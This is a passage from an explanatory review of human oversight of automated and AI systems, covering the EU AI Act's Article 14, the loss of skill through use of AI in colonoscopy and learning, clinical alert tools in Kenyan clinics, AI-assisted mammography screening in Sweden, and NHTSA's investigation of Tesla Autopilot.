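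Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current laws rely on oversight. They add that developers often train systems on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical. This reply is convincing for now, but the case for having a person approve routine actions would weaken if agents became much more reliable.

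### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal duty of oversight is in the EU's AI Act, and it applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

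- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Two checks help most when the checkers work independently, because otherwise the second may defer to the first as well as to the machine.

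Sterz and colleagues find that the list covers most of their conditions. Being able to understand the system and interpret its output gives a person epistemic access, and being able to override and stop the system requires causal power and self-control. The list has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, although fines give organisations a reason to comply. It also mentions the system's output but not its input, and the benefits officer would need to see the input to notice that the software had confused two people.

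The clause on automation bias is unusual in naming a single psychological tendency. Sterz and colleagues think it looks out of place, since exhaustion, low motivation and other biases matter too. Awareness of the bias may also achieve little, since most students in Bahner and colleagues' study who received only a warning still missed the first failure.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the clause for focusing on providers and so failing to adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the benefits officer's screen, but her employer decides that she must review 60 cases a day. Article 14 does let providers specify measures for deployers, such as her employer, to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

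It is unclear how to prove that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define a clear standard and to decide when people understand a system's limits well enough. An inspector could easily confirm that a stop button exists, but checking whether officers reject wrong scores would require a test with known errors. Someone would still have to decide how many missed errors are too many.

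These duties do not apply yet, because the regulation that softened the AI literacy duty in July 2026 also postponed them. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Those in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Those covered by existing EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |

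Systems in the first group that are already on the market by December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. If the benefits office's software counts as high-risk and is already in use, the office could have almost four more years before it has to comply.

Orrick reports that difficulties with technical standards contributed to the delay. Waiting for standards is reasonable if they will specify how providers should test oversight, because a rushed rule could lead to stop buttons and warnings that protect nobody. But waiting harms claimants, and some of the improvements they need do not depend on a standard. The office could show its officers the records behind each score, and keep paying claimants until an officer has made a decision.

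## Loss of skill through use of AI

A benefits officer can correct an AI system's proposals only while she knows how to judge a claim herself. If the system does most of the judging, she may slowly lose that knowledge. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In a typical plant, they watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

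Operators then get less practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge adds that operators develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

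When operators have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, and they need unusual actions to control it. They also know little about its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators responding to an alarm have no time to do this. They now need more skill than before, even though they have had less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

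Bainbridge also reports a concern that the next generation of supervisors would never have had the chance to learn manual skills. The first people to supervise automated plants still had those skills because they had once run the plants by hand.

Bainbridge drew on research into manual control, memory and attention, but did not measure operators' skills before and after automation. Her argument gives good reasons to expect skills to decline, but no estimate of how fast or by how much.

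### Three effects that are easy to confuse

People who use AI for a task, such as finding small fractures on X-rays, can lose the skill, fail to acquire it, or keep it but lose confidence in it. Establishing each of these outcomes requires different evidence.

| Effect | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A radiologist misses more fractures without AI than she did before she started using it | Tests of the same people without AI, before and after they use it, and of similar people who never use it |
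| Never acquiring a skill | A trainee who has always had AI cannot find fractures without it | Beginners assigned at random to learn with or without AI, then tested without it |
| Losing confidence | A radiologist finds as many fractures as ever but doubts her own reading | Measures of both confidence and performance without AI |

Researchers need to compare people who use AI with people who never do, because performance can change for other reasons, such as a heavier workload. To find out whether a loss of skill lasts, researchers also need to test people some time after they stop using AI. A radiologist who has come to expect AI help might look less carefully on a day without it, then recover within weeks.

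### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Researchers usually judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

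In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

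| | Before AI | After AI, software off | After AI, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The comparison was not randomised, and the centres' work changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients examined without AI had come for a colonoscopy, so a change in the mix of patients is hard to rule out.

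They also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Busier doctors may have looked for less time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers the missing times important and thinks the adjustment probably did not remove all the differences between the patients.

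Doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. This adds to the doubt about whether they lost skill. If they did, the software might have made up for only part of the loss, but a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

The centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) had the largest fall (12.1 percentage points). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas are more likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

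*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger Norwegian study, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The doctors carried out 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

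| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but those with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the gain nearly disappeared.

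Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on their attention continued. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the software and may not have relied on it much.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for nearly two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

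*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a three-year study at one Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had the detection software. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the software. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement through practice could again have masked a loss of skill.

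Sánchez treats the Polish finding as cautiously as other evidence that AI harms clinicians' performance. The other two studies support this caution, because they make a large, lasting loss of skill look less likely. However, the Polish doctors may still have become less watchful while they were used to having AI help.

### Learning with AI

Experiments on learning give stronger evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomised experiment in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. During practice sessions, some pupils could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version designed as a tutor, and the rest had only their books and notes. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

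Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did better than the book group during practice but worse in the exam. Many had used the chatbot to get answers. Pupils with the tutor did even better during practice and about as well as the book group in the exam. The tutor avoided the harm but did not clearly improve what pupils could do alone.

In a 2026 study connected with Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then tested them all without it. Those who had used AI scored lower on average and had not finished the work significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning.

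Both experiments tested people soon after a short period of learning. They show that AI can help people finish an exercise while they learn less from it, but not whether the gap would last through years of school or work. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also did better while they had AI and then returned to roughly their earlier level, but did not end up measurably worse.

### Confidence without a test of skill

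Business News This Week reports on a 2026 study by Sarah Baldeo, published by the American Psychological Association, in which 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada used AI for ten simulated work tasks, such as planning with incomplete information. Afterwards, 58% agreed that AI "did most of the thinking". These people also reported less confidence in their own reasoning and a weaker sense that the ideas were theirs. Those who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence.

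The results are correlational. Letting AI do the thinking may reduce people's confidence in their own reasoning, but people who already doubt their reasoning may also let AI do more of it. The study used self-reports, so it cannot show whether participants' reasoning had become worse.

Whether a worker has lost skill or only confidence affects what an employer should do. If a benefits officer can still judge claims well but doubts herself, showing her how well she did on past cases might be enough. If she has lost the skill, reassurance would make her more likely to act on bad judgments.

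### Ways to keep a skill

The simplest remedy is to do some of the work without AI. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. In one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual control. The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* describes a commentary in which Omer Ahmad of University College London recommends that doctors regularly practice without AI.

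The colonoscopy studies offer some evidence on whether regular work without AI preserves skill, although none was designed to test this. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent the fall. The Japanese centre also mixed examinations with and without AI, but detection without AI did not fall there. Researchers would need to assign doctors to different amounts of unaided work to learn how much is enough, or whether doctors also need to be told what they missed.

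Rotating people between jobs with and without AI applies the same idea over longer periods. It could keep more people in practice, but someone who returns to manual work only once a year may have forgotten a lot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people who oversee AI agents, but neither their paper nor the colonoscopy studies test whether it preserves skill.

Simulators let people practise handling rare failures without putting anyone at risk. Bainbridge argues that a crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that learning fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. Training operators only to follow instructions makes little sense, because operators are there to handle what the instructions leave out.

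In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, practice with missed faults helped students catch a later one. This gives some support to simulator practice, but it does not show how often an experienced person needs a refresher. A hospital could have its doctors look for adenomas in recorded examinations every few months, with the software off. This would show whether their detection was getting worse, though it would not give them practice in handling the camera.

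An AI system can also make the user do some of the thinking. It might ask a pupil how she would start a problem, give a hint, and show the answer only after she has tried. The mathematics experiment is the most direct evidence for this approach, because its tutor gave hints and largely avoided the loss in the exam. But the tutor also had the correct solutions and advice from teachers, so the experiment cannot show how much the hints alone helped. Baldeo advises people to try a problem before asking AI and to go without AI for two or three days each week, but Business News This Week reports no test of either habit.

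### Skills that people can let go

Not every lost skill is a safety problem. A pharmacist who can no longer do long division by hand can use another calculator if hers breaks. Keeping every old skill would take time that people could spend on more useful ones.

A practical test of whether losing a skill matters is whether anyone must still detect a failure or take over after one. Detecting a failure may require less skill than doing the work. A pharmacist who leaves exact calculations to a machine still needs enough arithmetic to notice that 400 mg cannot be right when she expected about 40 mg. A doctor who uses colonoscopy software needs much more skill, because the software gives no warning when it misses an adenoma and the doctor has to be able to find it unaided.

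Whether someone must take over depends partly on how quickly a failure does harm. By Bainbridge's reasoning, a process that can shut down simply and cheaply should do so automatically. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes after a failure, a person may have time to work out what is wrong, provided they have kept the skill. If a failure does harm within seconds and engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response, Bainbridge says they should not build the process unless the consequences of failure are acceptable.

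Sometimes an organisation might accept a loss of skill because the AI improves results overall. Let *g* be the gain in the detection rate when the software is on, and *l* the loss when it is off. The average rate improves only if doctors have the software for a share of examinations greater than

*l* / (*g* + *l*)

Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. If the 6-point fall in detection in Poland was entirely a loss of skill, doctors would need to use the software in more than 6/14, or about 43%, of examinations for the gain to outweigh the loss.

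Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the gain, because the doctors working without AI may already have lost skill through using it. If that loss accounted for 6 of the 8 points, the real gain would be only 2 points and the threshold would rise to 75%. Zhou finds the suggestion hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The calculation also leaves out failures that happen while the software is on, when doctors don't know they need to look harder.

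People who do not use a skill every day may still need it to judge whether a new version of the software works or to teach the next doctors. A hospital could keep a small group in practice for these tasks, but that group could not cover for everyone else if the software failed across the hospital. To prepare for such a failure, the hospital would need enough doctors who can work without AI, or a way to postpone examinations until the software is running again.

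## Results in hospitals, on roads and in offices

Most of the experiments on interfaces and training lasted no more than a few hours and used invented cases. A hospital deciding whether to buy an alert system or pay for a course needs to know whether these measures still work after months of ordinary use, and whether combining two works better than using one.

### Why results may differ in practice

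Errors are usually rarer at work than in experiments, so people may be less alert to them. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, physicians judged that 7.8% of the AI's responses in 2024 contained potentially harmful recommendations. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists in breast screening read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

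Mistakes at work can also do more harm than mistakes in an experiment, since a clinician who accepts a wrong answer may injure a patient, while a study participant may lose ten cents. Higher stakes may not make people check more carefully, however. Drivers supervising partly automated cars risk their own lives, and many have crashed without braking.

A one-hour experiment can also miss habits that form over months. Users may stop reading alerts that rarely matter, or they may learn from the alerts and make fewer mistakes to begin with.

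Researchers who study ordinary use cannot ethically plant errors in the care of real patients. They usually compare overall results with and without a tool, so the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice are combined in a single figure. That figure helps a hospital decide whether to use the tool, but doesn't show how often its staff accept wrong advice.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. In the sample that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians changed nothing in response to 62% of the tool's answers. They acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the helpful ones.

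That contrast may exaggerate how readily clinicians adopted bad advice. The researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by leaving their plan unchanged, while following helpful advice usually meant changing it.

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes and evaluates this version, which sends the notes to GPT-4o automatically whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means it has a moderate concern, which the clinician can read or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before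 continuing, though they can keep their original plan.

Penda revised this design repeatedly. The software originally showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda then added the green tick. An early plan was to check the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda also made missing medical history less likely to trigger a red alert, because the software was interrupting clinicians too often.

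From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, across nearly 40,000 visits. In the first month, clinicians with the tool had initial training but little further encouragement. From 1 March, colleagues and managers coached them on using it. Penda also told each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved and how this compared with their peers, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well.

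A panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choosing tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
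| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that, during the period of active support, physicians rating the visits found a treatment error in about 57% of those without the tool and 49% of those with it. The physicians were strict, and when two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair.

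### What active support added

Clinicians paid more attention to alerts after the support began. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. The share later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

It is less certain that the coaching caused the larger reduction in errors. The group without the tool helps to rule out seasonal changes in patients, but the group that had it gained practice and got better software as well as coaching. In the first month, the software had often responded too slowly, and its red alerts had not been reliably visible. Penda's engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

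A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the differences between the two periods in diagnosis and treatment could also be due to chance. Only the difference in history-taking reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it does so narrowly. For the choice of tests, the reduction was slightly smaller in the second period.

Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians could also have learned to write notes in a way that triggered fewer red alerts. Testing both groups with the alerts switched off would help to distinguish these explanations.

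The improvement came with longer visits, which lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though that time also helped them avoid other errors.

OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The company also helped with the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the visits, and the tool ran on its model. The raters were not told which group each visit came from, which limits the bias this could cause, but both OpenAI and Penda, which had built the tool, had an interest in a good result.

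OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) credits the result to a capable model, a design that fitted clinicians' work, and active deployment. It also says that model performance is no longer the limiting factor, but the study cannot support this claim because every clinician who had the tool used the same model.

### Whether patients did better

The 2025 study found no clear benefit to patients. Among those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

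A randomised trial started in the same network four days after the study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and dying. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the health charity PATH sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it.

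Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other.

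The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

The tool did improve the clinicians' notes. Six Kenyan physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with AI. The reduction in treatment errors in the 2025 study is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.3. The two studies used different raters and scales, so the higher ratio doesn't show that the tool worked better in the trial.

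However, the trial introduced no extra incentives to use the tool, so active support may not have been essential, although clinicians coached in March and April may have kept their new habits. Some clinicians in the trial's control group had probably used the tool in the earlier study, which could have hidden part of its effect.

Clinicians still left much of the advice unused. The physician panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' responses clinically unjustified. An alert that clinicians have to acknowledge can therefore still have little effect on what they do.

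### Sharing out the reading of mammograms

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested a different kind of measure, which changed how many people read each image. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the trial's AI group, software first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the images with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

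If the software put 100 of 1,000 women in the high-risk group, this arrangement would cut the number of readings radiologists make from 2,000 to 1,100, or by 45%.

The first published analysis covered 80,033 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

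*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the later results.

| Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower |
| Interval cancers | 12% lower, not statistically significant |
| Sensitivity | 6.7% higher, statistically significant |
| Specificity | 98.5% in both groups |

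Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detects, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. Interval cancers are those found between screenings. They matter because a higher detection rate could come partly from finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Fewer interval cancers would suggest that screening had caught more of the dangerous ones.

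The trial's non-inferiority test for interval cancers was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. The 12% difference is therefore good evidence that using fewer readers did not increase interval cancers, but weaker evidence that AI reduced them. The position paper adds that most of the extra cancers detected were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and describes this as a sign of real benefit. Longer follow-up would be needed to show whether fewer women die.

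The result is compatible with Dratsch's mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions badly misled even very experienced radiologists, because a system that is usually right can improve detection overall while still misleading people when it is wrong. The Swedish arrangement also kept a second reader for the women most likely to have cancer, but only one person could catch a cancer that the software wrongly rated as low-risk.

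The workload in the trial fell because one person read most of the images. Removing a reader is very unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the extra detection probably came from the decision support or from radiologists looking harder at images they knew were high-risk. The trial cannot separate these two explanations because it compared the whole arrangement with standard reading.

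Hospitals could also keep both radiologists and use the software as a third reader whose results they do not see. *AI software as a third reader* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any image above a set risk score went to a joint review even if neither radiologist had selected it. This approach protected the radiologists' first readings from automation bias, but it does not save them time.

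### Monitoring drivers

Tesla's Autopilot is an SAE Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded some because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged.

In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died. For the 109 of these crashes with enough data, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

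| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. As in the Tempe crash, an attentive driver would often have had time to stop or steer away.

The cars checked whether drivers were engaged, and the drivers had met Tesla's criteria. In eleven crashes that NHTSA examined, nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during the final use of Autopilot. The system detected hands on the steering wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road, so an inattentive driver may never get an alert.

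Other parts of the design discouraged supervision. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and switched its own steering off if they persisted. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The regulator also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to expect too much. It concluded that Tesla was unusual in pairing a weak driver-engagement system with automation that drivers could use in a wide range of conditions. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA called the resulting mismatch between drivers' expectations and the system's abilities a "critical safety gap".

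Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 and changed the software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, so that a driver who overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control;
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and similar controls off the highway;
- closer monitoring just after the driver starts Autopilot;
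- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger and more prominent alerts on some models.

Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles (nearly 99%) by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is far more than a course for drivers could reach, but the figure does not measure whether drivers paid more attention or whether the remedy prevented crashes.

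In 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal collisions of the kind described above. Its test centre found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered. On cars already on the road, the one-pull option was off by default, and the driver could change the setting while driving.

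Twenty crashes cannot show whether the remedy failed, because the risk also depends on how far people drove. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage with and without the new software. Crashes are also hard to count, because Tesla's automatic reports come mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

Crash files also leave out drivers who looked up after an alert and avoided a collision. The investigation is therefore good evidence that drivers could pass Tesla's attention check without paying attention, but it does not show how many crashes a better check would prevent. Tesla made the five changes in one update, so even a clear fall in crashes would not show whether the suspensions, closer monitoring or larger alerts had caused it.

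The regulator has since raised concerns about Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving system. Claims Journal's *US Ends Probe into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA moved a separate investigation of that system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to a stage that typically precedes a potential recall. This step does not show whether the Autopilot remedy worked.

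### What people say about their own work

Surveys are a cheaper way to find out how people use AI at work, but the answers can differ from the records. In the OpenAI-funded study in Kenya, 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered an anonymous survey, rating its effect on the quality of their care on a five-point scale. All 36 said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial.

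The records also show an improvement, but a smaller one than these answers might suggest, and about half of visits still had treatment errors. The 21 clinicians who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic, and those who did reply could not easily know how many mistakes they would have made without the tool. Their comments were more useful than their ratings because they identified faults that Penda could fix, such as the tool recommending drugs that were not available locally.

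Patients' answers have similar limits. Among 826 patients interviewed in the later trial, satisfaction was the same in both groups, although the physicians rated the AI group's notes more highly. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect the difference reflects whether patients felt they had received the medicine they needed. A clinic that tried to maximise satisfaction could end up prescribing more antibiotics.

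An office that asks its staff whether they check AI output faces the same problem. One employee may answer yes because she looks up every figure, and another because he reads the text once for tone. Employees may likewise say they have been trained whether they took a 20-hour course or watched a five-minute video. They also have a reason to overstate how much they check if their manager will see the results.

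Records of what people do, such as Anthropic's logs of its coding agent, are better evidence, but they may not show how closely people were paying attention. The strongest evidence of whether a measure works comes from a randomised trial that counts errors or harm. An office could run a small trial of this kind using planted mistakes.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the automation does | Interface or workflow | Training and support | Outcome | Strength of design |
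|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penda, 2024 | Advises on request | Text box | Orientation | 62% of answers changed nothing | Weak: review of records without a comparison group |
| Penda, early 2025 | Checks notes automatically | Three levels of alert | Training, then coaching and feedback | Fewer errors in notes; no clear effect on patients | Fairly strong: clinicians randomised, raters blinded, but the developer paid |
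| Penda trial, 2025 | The same | The same | No extra incentives | Better notes; no clear effect on patients | Strong, but too small to detect a modest benefit to patients |
| MASAI | Estimates risk and supports reading | One or two readers according to risk | Not tested separately | More cancers found with 44% less reading | Strong: large randomised trial |
| Autopilot | Steers and controls speed | Checks and alerts for attention | Not tested separately | Avoidable crashes, some of them after the remedy | Weak for the remedy's effect: crash records without a reliable rate |

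MASAI gives the clearest support for changing the workflow, and the Penda studies support using automatic alerts to improve documented decisions. None of the cases tested training on its own, so they can't show how training compares with redesign.

Penda could separate the effects of alerts and coaching by comparing four groups of clinicians, who would get alerts only, coaching only, both or neither. The coaching-only group would not need to see alerts, because the software can run silently and coaches could discuss the problems it found.

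Suppose clinicians make treatment errors in 57% of visits without alerts or coaching, 54% with alerts alone, 55% with coaching alone and 49% with both. Alerts alone reduce the error rate by three percentage points and coaching alone by two, which adds up to five. Using both reduces it by eight, and the extra three points come from combining them.

Detecting such an extra effect takes about four times as many visits as detecting an equally large effect of a single measure in the same trial, because the calculation depends on the differences between all four groups. The trial would need roughly 35,000 rated visits for an 80% chance of detecting it, before allowing for differences between clinicians. Physicians rated fewer than 6,000 visits in the 2025 study.

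Language models could rate the rest more cheaply. In Korom and colleagues' study, two OpenAI models agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another. But the models' ratings tended to show larger benefits from the tool than the physicians' ratings did, perhaps because clinicians had learned to write notes that a similar model would rate well. Physicians would still have to rate a random sample from all four groups, to check that the models' ratings did not show a benefit where the alerts had improved only the notes.
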